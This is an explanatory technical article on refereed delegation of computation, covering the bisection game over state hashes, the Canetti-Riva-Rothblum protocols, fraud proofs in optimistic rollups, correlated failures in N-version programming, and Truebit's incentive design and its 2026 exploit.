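# Refereed delegation and fraud proofs: settling disputes over computation with a weak referee

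## How a weak referee can settle a dispute between two servers

Refereed delegation of computation is a family of protocols that let a party with little computing power learn the result of a long computation from powerful servers it does not trust. The weak party, acting as referee, gives the same job to two or more servers and accepts the answer if they all agree. If they disagree, it questions them until it has narrowed the disagreement to a single elementary step, then runs that step itself and rejects the server that got it wrong. This works as long as at least one server is honest, even if the referee does not know which one.

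Canetti, Riva and Rothblum set out the general protocol in *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013) with ordinary cloud computing in mind, but its largest use has been on blockchains. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) traces the dispute systems of Arbitrum and Optimism, two large networks built on the Ethereum blockchain, back to this protocol, and adapts it to check the output of neural networks. Proposals for debate between AI systems, in which a human judge is the weak party, have much the same structure.

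### Voting, proving and refereeing

Suppose a client wants the output of a program that takes *T* steps, where *T* might be a trillion, but can run only a few of those steps itself. It can rent a more powerful machine, but then it has to worry about whether the output is correct. A rented machine can go wrong because of bad configuration, corrupted data, failing hardware or a cheating operator (Walfish and Blumberg, 2015, *Verifying computations without reexecuting them*). The client sees only the output, so a wrong result is hard to detect.

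A client can send the job to several servers and take the majority answer, which works if most of the servers are honest and their failures are independent. Walfish and Blumberg doubt that the failures are independent, since cloud providers tend to run the same hardware and software everywhere, and one bug can therefore produce the same wrong answer on most of the servers. An honest majority isn't assured on an open network either, because one party can pose as many participants (a *Sybil attack*) and outvote everyone else.

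*VerSum* (van den Hooff, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2014), a system for outsourcing computations over large public logs, requires that the client get the correct result even if every server returns a different one. If five servers return five different answers, voting cannot identify the correct one, but a referee can settle disputes between two servers at a time, discard the loser of each, and finish with the correct answer, provided one of the five had it.

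A client can also use a single server if that server attaches a *validity proof*, a short cryptographic proof that the result is correct, which the client checks in a fraction of the time the computation took. According to Anchuri and colleagues, the overhead for the server of producing such proofs is typically a thousand times the original computation or more. Refereeing ordinarily adds far less work because, as Ye, Misra and colleagues (2022) point out in *Specular*, servers that agree have no additional computing to do.

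### Committing to a machine's state

The referee asks about the *state* of the machine, which is everything that determines what it will do next. This consists of the contents of its memory and registers, including its place in the program. The program starts in state S₀, each step turns one state into the next, and the run ends in S_T. A state can take up gigabytes, too much to send to a weak client forty times, so the servers send hashes of the states instead.

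A cryptographic hash function turns an input of any length into a short output of fixed length, commonly 32 bytes. The same input always gives the same output, and nobody can feasibly find two different inputs that give the same output. A server can therefore commit to its state by sending a hash of it, called a *state commitment*, because it cannot later produce a different state with the same hash. The referee can also compare two large states by comparing their hashes.

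At the end of the dispute, the referee must verify that a few words of the disputed machine's memory are genuine. A *Merkle tree* makes this possible. For a memory of four words, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the server hashes each word, then hashes the first two hashes together and the last two together, and finally hashes those two results into the root, which serves as the state commitment. To prove that the third word is *c*, the server sends *c*, the hash of *d*, and the joint hash of *a* and *b*. The referee hashes *c*, hashes the result with each of the other two values in turn, and checks that the final result matches the root. For a memory of about a billion words, the proof needs 30 hashes, which take up just under a kilobyte.

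If a step overwrites *c* with a new value, the referee can use the same path to compute the new root. It hashes the new value and combines it with the same neighbouring hashes, without seeing *a*, *b* or *d*. Nehab and Teixeira (2022), in *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments*, use this to build a step function that works on hashes alone. The server supplies a log of every word the step reads or writes, each with its path, and the referee uses the log to compute the new commitment from the old one.

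### The bisection game

Servers A and B start from the same S₀ but have sent different commitments for S_T. The referee tracks a disputed interval whose left end *l* starts at 0 and whose right end *r* starts at *T*. It then proceeds as follows.

1. If *r* is just one step after *l*, go to 4.
2. Ask both servers for their commitment to the state at the midpoint *m*, halfway between *l* and *r* (rounded down if necessary).
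3. If the two commitments match, move the left end to *m*. If they differ, move the right end to *m*. Go back to 1.
4. Obtain the words of memory that the one remaining step touches, with their Merkle paths, and check them against the commitment on which both servers agreed at *l*. Run the step, compute the new commitment, and reject the server whose commitment at *r* does not match it.

A server that fails to answer in time loses. If the program halts early, Nehab and Teixeira keep the machine in its final state for the remaining steps, so that both runs have the same length.

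A program that adds up the first eight square numbers, one per step, is small enough to follow by hand. Its state is a running total that starts at 0. Server A reports 204 and server B reports 203. These are the totals each of them holds after every step:

| After step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server A | 0 | 1 | 5 | 14 | 30 | 55 | 91 | 140 | 204 |
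| Server B | 0 | 1 | 5 | 14 | 30 | 55 | 90 | 139 | 203 |

The referee sees none of this at the outset except the starting value and the two final answers. It asks for three midpoints (plain numbers here, hashes in a real system):

| Round | Disputed interval | Midpoint | A's total | B's total | Interval left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 8 | 4 | 30 | 30 | 4 to 8 |
| 2 | 4 to 8 | 6 | 91 | 90 | 4 to 6 |
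| 3 | 4 to 6 | 5 | 55 | 55 | 5 to 6 |

Both servers now accept that the total after step 5 was 55, and they disagree about step 6, which adds 36. The referee does that one addition, gets 91, and rejects server B.

### Why a dishonest server cannot escape

In every round, the servers agree on the state at the left end of the interval and disagree on the state at the right end. This invariant holds at the start because they agree on S₀, which defines the job, and disagree on S_T, or there would be no dispute. If they agree on the state at the midpoint, the midpoint becomes the new left end; otherwise it becomes the new right end. Either way, the interval halves and the invariant still holds. When one step remains, the servers agree on the state before it and disagree on the state after it.

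We assume that one of the two servers is honest and has computed correctly throughout, so any state on which both agree is correct. The step from that state has only one correct outcome, and the honest server has already committed to it.

Server B cannot avoid a false step by changing its midpoint answers. Suppose that in round two it gives the true total, 91, for step 6. The dispute moves to the interval from 6 to 8, and B has to get from 91 to 203 in two steps that add 49 and 64. If it gives 140 for step 7, its eighth step is false; if it gives 139, its seventh is. B can only choose which false step the referee will run. For the same reason, the game can end at any step where the servers agree just before it and disagree just after it. This need not be the first step at which their records differ, although descriptions of the game often say it is.

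Some systems also prevent each side from making up its answers as it goes. *Game of Coding* (Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali, 2026) describes a variant in which each side puts all its intermediate results into a Merkle tree and commits to the root before the questioning begins. The search then runs down the two trees, from the roots to the first leaf where they differ.

The argument assumes that at least one server is honest. If both return the same false result, the referee sees agreement and accepts it. The argument also assumes that a cheat cannot find hash collisions. Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, observe that a cheat who could find fake states with the same hashes as two consecutive real ones could pass off a false computation, since the opponent would accept both hashes and the step between the fake states would check out.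 Longer hashes can make this arbitrarily unlikely. Finally, the computation must be deterministic, so that every honest machine passes through exactly the same states. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues regard this as a serious limit for approximate arithmetic, where two honest servers can differ in the last digit, because comparing hashes cannot distinguish a small difference from a large one.

### What a dispute costs

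Each round halves the interval, so a computation of *T* steps needs about log₂(*T*) rounds and then one step of actual execution. Since 2⁴⁰ is roughly 1.1 trillion, 40 rounds are enough for a dispute over a trillion steps, and doubling the length of the computation adds one round. With 32-byte hashes, the two servers together send about 2,560 bytes of midpoint commitments over those 40 rounds, plus the Merkle paths for the last step. Nehab and Teixeira give the referee's effort as O(*k* log *T* + *k* log *s*), where *k* is the size of a hash and *s* is the size of the memory. The first term covers the search and the second covers the final check.

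The servers do more work than the referee. Nehab and Teixeira have each server keep a copy of the state at the left end of the interval and run forward from there, so that it doesn't have to restart the program for every midpoint. Reaching the first midpoint takes *T*/2 steps, the second *T*/4, and so on, which adds up to less than one further run of the whole program. The server must also hash its memory again in each round, which can take more work than running the steps if the program has a large memory.

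Rounds can be slow when every message has a deadline of hours or days, but sending more data in each round reduces the number needed. In Teutsch and Reitwießner's protocol, one side posts *c* commitments at a time, equally spaced over the disputed interval, and the other points to the first that is wrong. This takes log *T* / log *c* rounds. A sixteen-way split settles the trillion-step dispute in 10 rounds instead of 40, with sixteen hashes posted in each.

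### The referee on a blockchain

A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly, without a central authority. *Layer 1* is the base blockchain on which other systems rest, here usually Ethereum. It is a natural weak referee because the network's computers all repeat the same work, which makes its results trustworthy but leaves it very little capacity. Teutsch and Reitwießner compared the processing power that Bitcoin and Ethereum offered in 2017 to that of a typical smartphone.

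The referee is a *smart contract*, which Ethereum's *Introduction to smart contracts* defines as a program that runs on the blockchain. It has its own balance, runs as programmed, and no user controls it. It can hold both opponents' money, receive their moves in turn, enforce the deadlines and run the disputed step.

A *rollup* is a chain that executes its transactions outside layer 1 and publishes the transaction data and commitments to the resulting states on layer 1. According to Akbari Nodehi and colleagues, rollups of all kinds secure more than $40 billion in assets. Users enter by depositing money in a layer 1 contract, which pays it out according to the rollup states it has accepted. If the contract accepts a false state, a thief could withdraw other people's deposits.

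The *proposer* posts a claimed state on layer 1, and a *challenger* is anyone who disputes it. The two play the bisection game with the contract as referee. A *fraud proof* is evidence that makes the contract reject a false claim. Each party puts up a *bond*, a deposit that the loser forfeits. Under the scheme in *Optimistic Rollups*, a page of Ethereum's documentation, the contract gives part of a defeated proposer's bond to the challenger and destroys the rest, so that two colluding accounts cannot stage a dispute for free.

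Challengers must act within a limited time, called the *challenge window*. It usually lasts about seven days, according to Ethereum's documentation, and Arbitrum typically uses 6.4 days. The contract holds withdrawals that depend on the claim until the window closes, so moving money out of such a rollup takes about a week unless someone advances it for a fee.

Systems of this kind are *optimistic*, meaning that a claim stands unless someone disputes it. The proposer attaches no proof, and the contract examines the computation only if someone objects. In the original setting, the client receives answers from both servers, so it always gets a true answer alongside a false one. The contract receives only one proposer's claim and treats silence from everyone else as agreement. Ye and colleagues note that a rollup also has no fixed committee of servers to consult, so designers usually try to let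 anyone take part and rely on at least one participant being honest. That participant has to be watching, have the data and get its challenge onto layer 1 before the window closes, because a false claim that nobody disputes in time becomes final just as a true one does.

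## Refereed delegation: the protocols of Canetti, Riva and Rothblum

Refereed games began in complexity theory about twenty years before anyone proposed them for cloud computing. Kol and Raz credit the model to Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz in *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation* (2014). In this model, a referee with limited time exchanges private messages with two servers (the theory papers call them provers) that have unlimited computing power. One server tries to convince the referee that a statement is true, and the other that it is false. The server that is right follows the protocol honestly, but the referee does not know which one it is.

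In "Making Games Short" (1997), Feige and Kilian worked out which problems such a referee can decide. In a game of one round, it can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE, which a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the length of the input. With polynomially many rounds, it can decide exactly the problems in EXP, which a computer can solve in exponential time. *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* credits Feige and Kilian with proving that these games can decide every problem in EXP, and Koller and Megiddo with proving that they can decide no others. With a single server, the referee can decide only the problems in PSPACE, even over polynomially many rounds.

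These results put no limit on the servers' work, so they do not solve the delegation problem as they stand. A client who wants the output of a trillion-step program needs an honest server to finish in time polynomial in the program's running time, and preferably not much longer than the program itself takes. Feige and Kilian's one-round protocol does not ensure this even for easy problems. Kol and Raz note that its servers may take more than polynomial time even for computations that need only logarithmic memory, and therefore only polynomial time.

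In *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (2011), Canetti, Riva and Rothblum kept the referee and the honest-server assumption but reduced the servers' work to what a rented machine can do, using a protocol that relies on hashing. Their *Two protocols for delegation of computation* (2012) added a single-round protocol that needs no hash function.

### What the client can count on

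Let *f* be the function the client wants to compute, *x* the input, and P₁, …, P_N the servers. If at least one server follows the protocol, the client outputs *f*(*x*) with probability at least 1 − ε, for some small ε, whatever the other servers do. The client must do far less work than computing *f*(*x*) requires, and the honest server's work must be polynomial in the work of computing *f*(*x*).

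Protocols with a single server give the client a weaker guarantee. In Kol and Raz's definition, the client ends up with either *f*(*x*) or the symbol ⊥, which means that the server cheated and the client has no answer. With a second, honest server, the client gets *f*(*x*) even if the first server cheats.

Kol and Raz require only that, for each function and input, at least one server be honest, so server A may cheat on one job and server B on the next. The model assumes this honesty and does not address who would pay for it, a problem that the blockchain project Truebit later took up.

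### The protocol of 2011

The 2011 protocol is the bisection game applied to a Turing machine, the textbook model of a computer that reads and writes one cell of a long tape at a time. The machine's full state consists of the tape's contents, the reading head's position and the machine's internal state. *Outsourcing Computation* (2019) represents a run as a table with one row for each of the *T* steps and one column for each of the *S* cells of tape. The referee searches through the rows, and its final check reads only a small part of the last two rows it reaches.

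People don't write real programs for Turing machines, but using one makes the final check almost as small as possible. Each step reads one cell, overwrites it and moves the head one place. The client therefore needs the internal state, the head's position, the content of that cell and its Merkle path to compute the commitment to the next state.

The security proof shows that any successful cheat can be used to find hash collisions. If a cheating program regularly beats an honest server, anyone can run the program, the honest server and the client together on one machine and record the run. Both servers agreed on the commitment before the disputed step, and the honest server computed it from the true state. If the client rejects the honest server, it must have used a false cell whose path led to that same commitment.

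There are now two paths from one root to the same cell, one ending in the true content and the other in the false content. Since the hashes are equal at the root and the contents differ at the bottom, two different inputs must have given the same hash at some node along the way. This is a collision, and finding it took little more work than running the computation and the cheat. The cheat is therefore infeasible if collisions are infeasible to find.

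Canetti and colleagues state the result for "any efficiently computable function" because this argument doesn't cover computations that take exponential time. A search of that length can always find a collision. The protocol is therefore *computationally sound*, meaning that its guarantee holds against cheats with realistic computing power but could fail against one with unlimited power.

### From two servers to many

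With *N* servers, the client referees one disagreeing pair at a time. Each dispute eliminates the loser, or both servers if both fail, so there are at most *N* − 1 disputes. For five servers and a trillion-step program, this means at most four disputes of 40 rounds each.

When a server loses a dispute, the client must eliminate only that server, not every server that gave the same answer. A dishonest server can report the correct answer and then lose on purpose, so rejecting its answer would also eliminate any honest server that reported it.

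### Quin

Canetti and colleagues also adapted the protocol to x86, the instruction set of most PCs and servers, and built a prototype called Quin that works on Windows executables. In this version, a step is one processor instruction. This is much more practical than using a Turing machine, because the client can delegate a compiled program without first translating it into a mathematical form.

A server in such a system must stop a running program after an exact number of instructions and hash its state, and the client must execute a single instruction in isolation. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* cites existing tools for both jobs: DynInst, an interface for inserting code into running programs, and PyEmu, a Python emulator for Intel's 32-bit instruction set. Ordinary programs also read the clock, open files and run several threads at once, any of which can make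 two honest machines execute the same program differently, so the servers must fix all of these in advance for their hashes to match.

The researchers tried several parameter settings on live cloud servers and concluded that the protocol was practical and efficient for both the servers and the client. According to *Refereed Learning* (2025), one of their protocols is in commercial use.

### One round, with no hash function

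The bisection game takes dozens of rounds. The 2012 protocol needs only one, in which the client sends each server a set of questions, gets the answers and decides. It is *statistically sound*, meaning that even a cheating server with unlimited computing power succeeds only with a small probability. At the time, all known one-round protocols for a single server were only computationally sound.

This protocol covers a narrower range of computations, which must be written as Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates arranged in layers. A circuit's size *s* reflects its number of gates and wires, and its depth *d* is its number of layers. The protocol handles *log-space uniform NC* circuits. NC circuits have polynomial size but are very shallow, so their work splits well among many processors running in parallel. Log-space uniform means that a machine with very little memory can work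 out the circuit's layout, so the client never has to store the whole circuit.

Canetti and colleagues combined two older techniques, and Kol and Raz independently combined the same two into a similar protocol. The steps below follow Kol and Raz's version.

The first ingredient is *arithmetization*, which Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum used in 2008 to delegate circuits to a single server. It replaces logic with arithmetic. If *a* and *b* are bits, then *a* AND *b* is *ab*, and *a* OR *b* is *a* + *b* − *ab*. The values of the gates in a layer define a polynomial of low degree that passes through them. A layer with two gates, at positions 0 and 1 with values 1 and 0, gives the polynomial 1 − *t*. At *t* = 5 this equals −4, which has no meaning in the circuit but is useful for checking. Two different polynomials of degree at most *D* agree at no more than *D* points. If the client tests a false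 polynomial of degree 100 at a point chosen at random from a million, the client therefore fails to detect the error with probability at most 1 in 10,000.

Each layer's polynomial is a sum of products of values from the layer beneath it, closer to the input. The *sum-check protocol* uses this structure to reduce a claim about one layer at a single point to claims about the next layer at two points. The client works from the output to the input, where it can do the final evaluation itself in time nearly linear in the input's length. With one server, this takes many rounds, roughly in proportion to the circuit's depth. Each random point must stay secret until the server has answered the previous question, or the server could choose a false polynomial that passes the check at that point.

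Feige and Kilian's technique removes the waiting by hiding the points differently. The client chooses all its random points in advance, then sends the points to one server and curves that pass through them to the other. For each curve, the second server returns a polynomial that describes the layer's values along the whole curve, without knowing which point on it the client will test. The client also sends lines to the first server, but keeps the test points on them secret from it.

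The client then checks the polynomials in order, starting at the input layer, where it can compute the true value itself. In each check, it compares the polynomial's value at its secret point with a value that earlier checks have established. If a check fails, the client concludes that the polynomial's sender is dishonest and takes the other server's answer. The client compares the first false polynomial with a correct value, because everything before it was correct. In Kol and Raz's version, that polynomial passes with probability at most 1/log₂ *s*, about 2.5% for a circuit of size one trillion. This is high for a security guarantee, but Kol and Raz point to a method of Canetti and colleagues that lowers it by running several copies of the protocol in parallel.

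### Searching through the layers of a circuit

The one-round protocol exchanges about *d* · polylog(*s*) bits, where polylog(*s*) is some fixed power of log *s*. Communication therefore grows in proportion to the depth *d*, so the protocol suits shallow circuits better than deep ones. Kol and Raz show that *r* rounds reduce the communication to *d*^(1/*r*) · polylog(*s*). For a circuit with a million layers, the depth factor falls from 1,000,000 with one round to 1,000 with two and 100 with three.

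Their protocol uses all but the last round for a search much like the bisection game. The client asks both servers about a spread of layers and compares the values they give for each layer's polynomial at a random point. It looks for two nearby layers where the servers agree on the one closer to the input and disagree on the one closer to the output. In the last round, it applies the one-round protocol to the strip of circuit between them. The polynomial's value at a random point serves the same purpose as the hash of a state in the 2011 protocol, but requires no assumption about hash functions.

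| Protocol | Computations | Rounds | Data exchanged | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetization with one server | Circuits of size *s*, depth *d* | *d* · polylog(*s*) | *d* · polylog(*s*) | Statistical |
| Bisection over hashes | Any efficient program of *T* steps | About log₂ *T* | A few hashes per round and a final Merkle proof | Computational |
| One round, two servers | Circuits of size *s*, depth *d* | 1 | *d* · polylog(*s*) | Statistical |
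| *r* rounds, two servers | Circuits of size *s*, depth *d* | *r* | *d*^(1/*r*) · polylog(*s*) | Statistical |

Kol and Raz also suggest a way to prove circuit lower bounds. They consider a game in which two players each hold half of the input and question the same two servers. A proof that some function needs more than polylogarithmic communication in every such one-round game would show that no NC circuit can compute that function.

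### Replacing the client with a smart contract

The blockchain systems took up the hash-based protocol. Teutsch and Reitwießner credit the idea to Canetti, Riva and Rothblum and say that they later discovered it independently. A smart contract could not simply run the one-round protocol instead, because that protocol depends on secret random points and private channels, while everything a contract stores or receives is public. A cheating server that could read the other server's questions would learn where its own polynomials will be tested and could make them pass there. The bisection game needs no secrets, since the program determines the honest server's answers and a cheating server gains nothing by seeing them.

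A contract still differs from a private client. It runs only when someone sends it a transaction, it charges for every operation, and a lazy server can copy an answer that another server has already posted, so two matching answers may come from one computation. In *Refereed Delegation of Computation Using Smart Contracts*, Avizheh, Nabi and Safavi-Naini (2024) designed a two-server and an *n*-server protocol to handle the difficulties of using a contract as referee. They proved both secure in the Universal Composability framework, which requires a protocol to stay secure while other protocols run alongside it. They also built a proof of concept on Ethereum and calculated the cost of an example computation.

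### When every server makes the same mistake

None of these proofs helps if all the servers return the same wrong result, because then no dispute opens. This would be very unlikely if the servers' errors were independent. If each of two servers got one job in a thousand wrong, both would be wrong on only one job in a million. Engineers once made the same calculation for *N-version programming*, in which several teams each write a program from the same specification and the system takes a majority vote of the outputs.

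Knight and Leveson tested the calculation in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. They worked separately and were told not to discuss the project. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already undergone several million tests.

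Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But more than one program failed on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected from the individual failure rates if failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of the 1,255 inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, with a test statistic of 100.51 against a threshold of 2.33.

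The figures for single pairs of versions are worse. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on 936. Version 20 failed on all 323 inputs on which version 8 failed, whereas independent failures would have coincided on about 0.3 inputs on average. A client comparing the two would therefore never have found version 8 wrong while version 20 was right.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the programs used. Others overlooked one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. This mistake made one program fail on 37 inputs and another fail on 231, including the same 37. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder and lead different people to make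 similar mistakes. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other programs.

The experiment covered one problem, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degree courses. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that it fails. Sharp criticism from proponents of the method drew a published reply, *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Even so, the result shows that independence cannot be taken for granted, and it is hard to establish by testing. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very high levels of reliability that life-critical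 systems need. Showing that two versions fail together less than once in a billion runs would require billions of runs.

Knight and Leveson counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 results was wrong, so programs that failed together may have given different outputs. If two servers are both wrong but disagree, the referee can still accept a wrong answer. Suppose the program adds up the first eight squares, whose correct total is 204. Server C adds 8 instead of 9 at step 3 and ends with 203. Server D adds 34 instead of 36 at step 6 and ends with 202. The game narrows the dispute to step 3, where the referee finds that C is wrong and accepts D's answer of 202. Winning a dispute shows that the opponent made an error, but it shows that the winner is right only if one of the two servers was honest.

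### What diversity can repair

Using different operators, data centres and hardware protects against failures limited to one of them, provided the operators really are separate. Two servers under different names may belong to one company or rent machines from the same cloud provider.

Software diversity is harder to get, because the bisection game requires every honest server to pass through the same states. A vote could be taken on the outputs of Knight and Leveson's 27 programs, but a referee could not bisect a dispute between them, because their intermediate states don't match. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made extra versions of a program much cheaper to write, but the lower cost does not make those versions comparable step by step, or independent.

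The servers can, however, run the same program on separately written implementations of the same machine. If two teams each write an emulator for one instruction set, the emulators must produce the same state after every instruction, and a bug in one shows up as a disagreement that the referee can settle. But if both teams misread an obscure instruction in the same way, as programmers in the 1986 experiment made the same mistakes in geometry, the servers will agree on the wrong state.

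Adding emulators does not help detect a bug in the delegated program itself, because the referee counts whatever the program produces as correct. Honest servers will all report the faulty output and win any dispute over it. The referee also needs its own implementation of a single step, and an error there is more dangerous than one in a server. If the referee executes an instruction wrongly, a cheating server can steer the dispute to that instruction and beat a server that computed everything correctly.

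## Truebit: a verification game and the cost of checking

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum assume that one server is honest but don't explain why it would be. On a public blockchain anyone may check a claim, but nobody has to, and checking takes computing time. *Demystifying Incentives in the Consensus Computer* (Luu, Teutsch and colleagues, 2015) described the resulting problem for the miners who ran Ethereum at the time and called it the *verifier's dilemma*.

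Miners raced to solve a puzzle, and the winner added the next block of transactions to the chain and earned new coins and fees. The rules required the other miners to verify that block before building on it, but did not pay them for this work. Miners who took the time to verify fell behind in the race for the next block, but those who didn't risked building on an invalid block that the rest of the network would reject. Luu and colleagues argued that rational miners had good reason to accept blocks without checking them.

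Invalid branches of the Bitcoin blockchain persisted for a time in July 2015 because a large portion of miners had stopped verifying the blocks they extended, as Wilcox (2015) noted in *SPV Mining reveals a problematic incentive issue*. Smart contracts make skipping verification more tempting, since a contract can require much more computation than a payment does.

Teutsch and Reitwießner designed Truebit to take long computations away from miners and pay outsiders to run and check them. It builds on a game that rewards people for finding errors and penalizes false alarms, described in *How to verify computation with a rational network* (Jain, Saxena and colleagues, 2016).

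### Why a bounty alone leaves some cheating

Suppose checking a claim costs *c*, and a contract pays a bounty *B* to whoever proves a claim false. If a fraction *p* of claims are false, checking earns *pB* on average. A checker who cares only about money therefore checks only if *pB* is greater than *c*. If checking costs $10 and the bounty is $10,000, more than one claim in a thousand must be false for checking to be profitable.

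If nobody cheats, checkers earn nothing and stop, which makes cheating safe, so someone starts. If cheating becomes common, the checkers return and the cheats lose their bonds. The two sides balance when *pB* = *c*, so a fraction *c*/*B* of claims are false, or one in a thousand in this example. At that rate checkers break even, and they check just often enough that cheats break even too.

A bounty of $1 million would lower the rate to one in 100,000, but no bounty can lower it to zero. The bounty normally comes out of the cheater's bond, so a larger bounty also requires a larger bond from honest participants.

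Paying a flat fee for every check does not solve the problem either, because a checker can skip the check, report no errors and still collect the fee. Teutsch and Reitwießner concluded that a bounty works only if checkers can expect to find errors, so Truebit deliberately introduces some.

### A job on Truebit

In Truebit's 2017 design, a *task giver* requests a computation, a *solver* does it, and *verifiers* check it. Ethereum's miners act as *judges*.

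1. The task giver posts the program, the deadlines, a reward for the solver and the minimum deposit for taking part. The task giver also pays a tax into a common fund.
2. Solvers who have made the deposit bid for the job, and the bid that a miner includes in the next block wins.
3. The solver runs the program and posts a hash of the answer.
4. Verifiers, who have also made deposits, run the program themselves and may challenge the answer before the deadline.
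5. If nobody challenges, the solver reveals the answer and collects the reward. If someone does, the solver and the challenger play the verification game.

The game works like bisection but splits the disputed computation into many parts each round, rather than two. The solver posts the state commitments, and the challenger names the first wrong one. Whoever misses a deadline loses. When one step remains, the solver posts the pieces of state that the step touches, and the judges run the step on Ethereum.

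A challenger who loses forfeits their deposit, half to the solver and half to the common fund. When a solver loses, at most half of their forfeited deposit goes to paying the challengers and refunding the task giver's tax, and the rest goes to the common fund.

The last step must fit within Ethereum's limit on computation per block, and the description of the state change must fit in one transaction. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum had used x86 processor instructions, but Teutsch and Reitwießner considered these far too complicated. All participants must simulate the machine identically, because a slight difference between two simulators could cost an honest party its deposit. Teutsch and Reitwießner first chose Google's Lanai architecture, then moved to WebAssembly, an instruction format developed for web browsers. Truebit's version splits each WebAssembly instruction into smaller steps that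 each access only one data structure.

### Forced errors and the jackpot

Truebit requires the solver to submit a wrong answer in about one in a thousand jobs, chosen at random. Verifiers who catch this *forced error* share a *jackpot*. The selection method has to keep the choice secret from the verifiers and out of the solver's control.

Before taking any job, the solver picks a secret random string and posts its hash, which fixes the string without revealing it. After running the program, the solver posts the hashes of two answers, one correct and one deliberately wrong. Ethereum then produces its next block, whose hash nobody could have predicted. The solver hashes the secret string together with the block's hash. If the result falls below a set threshold, the solver must put forward the wrong answer; otherwise, it must put forward the correct one.

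Verifiers see only that the solver has chosen one of two hashes. They cannot compute the draw without the secret string, so they must run the program to check the answer. After the challenge period, the solver reveals the string and everyone can confirm the draw. A solver whose error was forced keeps its deposit and reveals the correct answer to the task giver.

Verifiers also keep their challenges secret until the deadline, because anyone who saw a challenge would know that there is a jackpot to share. They post a hash of a number whose value encodes their decision, and reveal the number afterwards.

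Forced errors keep *p* from falling below a minimum, because one answer in a thousand is wrong even if every solver is honest. At that rate, a verifier who spends $10 on each check breaks even with a jackpot of $10,000. The largest jackpot is a third of the common fund, so the fund would have to hold at least $30,000. The size of the fund therefore limits how large a computation Truebit can check securely.

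After an initial donation, the tax on task givers has to sustain the fund. Teutsch and Reitwießner estimated the tax at 500% to 5,000% of the cost of the computation, or $50 to $500 on a $10 job. Hiring a second server for ordinary refereed delegation adds about 100%. For Truebit's higher price, task givers get checking by strangers without having to assume that any of them is honest.

### One verifier under many names

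If challengers divided a fixed jackpot equally, a verifier could take most of it by challenging under many names. Truebit therefore halves the total with each additional challenge, so that *k* challenges share *J*/2^(*k*−1), where *J* is the jackpot for a single challenge. The table shows what happens to a jackpot of $10,000 when one honest verifier challenges under one name and a rival uses several:

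| Rival's identities | Total paid | Rival receives | Honest verifier receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5,000 | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| 2 | $2,500 | $1,667 | $833 |
| 3 | $1,250 | $938 | $313 |

Each extra name costs the rival money if the formula gives the total paid to all challengers, as it does in Teutsch and Reitwießner's security argument. In their step-by-step description of the protocol, however, each challenger receives that amount, so a second name would leave the rival's income unchanged.

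The rule also gives an attacker a cheap way to discourage other verifiers. Before submitting a false answer, the attacker can work as a verifier, wait for a forced error and challenge it a hundred times, which reduces the jackpot to almost nothing. If other verifiers then decide that checking no longer pays and leave, the attacker's false answer will go unchecked.

Teutsch and Reitwießner reply that verifiers should pick jobs at random and ignore who solved what before. If there are six verifiers per job on average and the attacker controls a sixth of them, the chance that at least one honest verifier picks the attacker's job is over 99%. But this calculation assumes that honest verifiers stay after losing their jackpots, and the attack is meant to drive them away.

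### What a solver and a verifier can do together

A solver can also act as a verifier under another name. When the protocol forces an error, Teutsch and Reitwießner expect the solver to challenge it and claim part of the jackpot. A single independent verifier who also challenges receives only a quarter of the full jackpot, so the tax has to be high enough for that share to attract one.

The pair could also submit a wrong answer for every job and challenge it, hoping to hit a forced error. Deposits must therefore be larger than the average jackpot per job. If the deposit were 10 ETH (ether, Ethereum's currency) and the average jackpot 1,000 ETH, a solver could make an average of 990 ETH per job without computing anything.

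A solver can also cheat by leaking the secret string to show that a job has no forced error. Verifiers then lose their reason to check that job, and the solver can submit a false answer. A later revision gives half of the solver's deposit to anyone who reports the leak and burns the other half. The original rules also gave verifiers little reason to check the second answer after a forced error, so a solver could prepare two wrong answers. Another revision prevents this by making verifiers say in advance which of the two they dispute.

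Collusion can still cause delay. A solver who submits a false answer and successfully challenges it under another name gets back at most half of the deposit, but the dispute takes time. If a contract will pay out 1,000 ETH depending on the answer and the deposit is 10 ETH, the party about to lose the 1,000 ETH may be willing to give up 5 ETH or more for the delay. Truebit has no way to measure what an answer is worth outside the system, so Teutsch and Reitwießner leave it to task givers to set larger deposits for such jobs.

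### The end of the deployed network

Truebit launched on Ethereum with its own token, TRU. Users could create new tokens by paying ether into a purchase contract, which held the ether in reserve, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Major DeFi Vulnerability Exposed* (2026). On 8 January 2026, an attacker drained 8,535 ETH, worth about $26.6 million, and TRU lost 99.9% of its value, according to The Block's *Truebit's native token TRU plunges 99.9% after $26 million exploit* (2026). CPO Magazine's *$26 Million Stolen in Truebit Crypto Hack* reported almost no trading in TRU since the attack.

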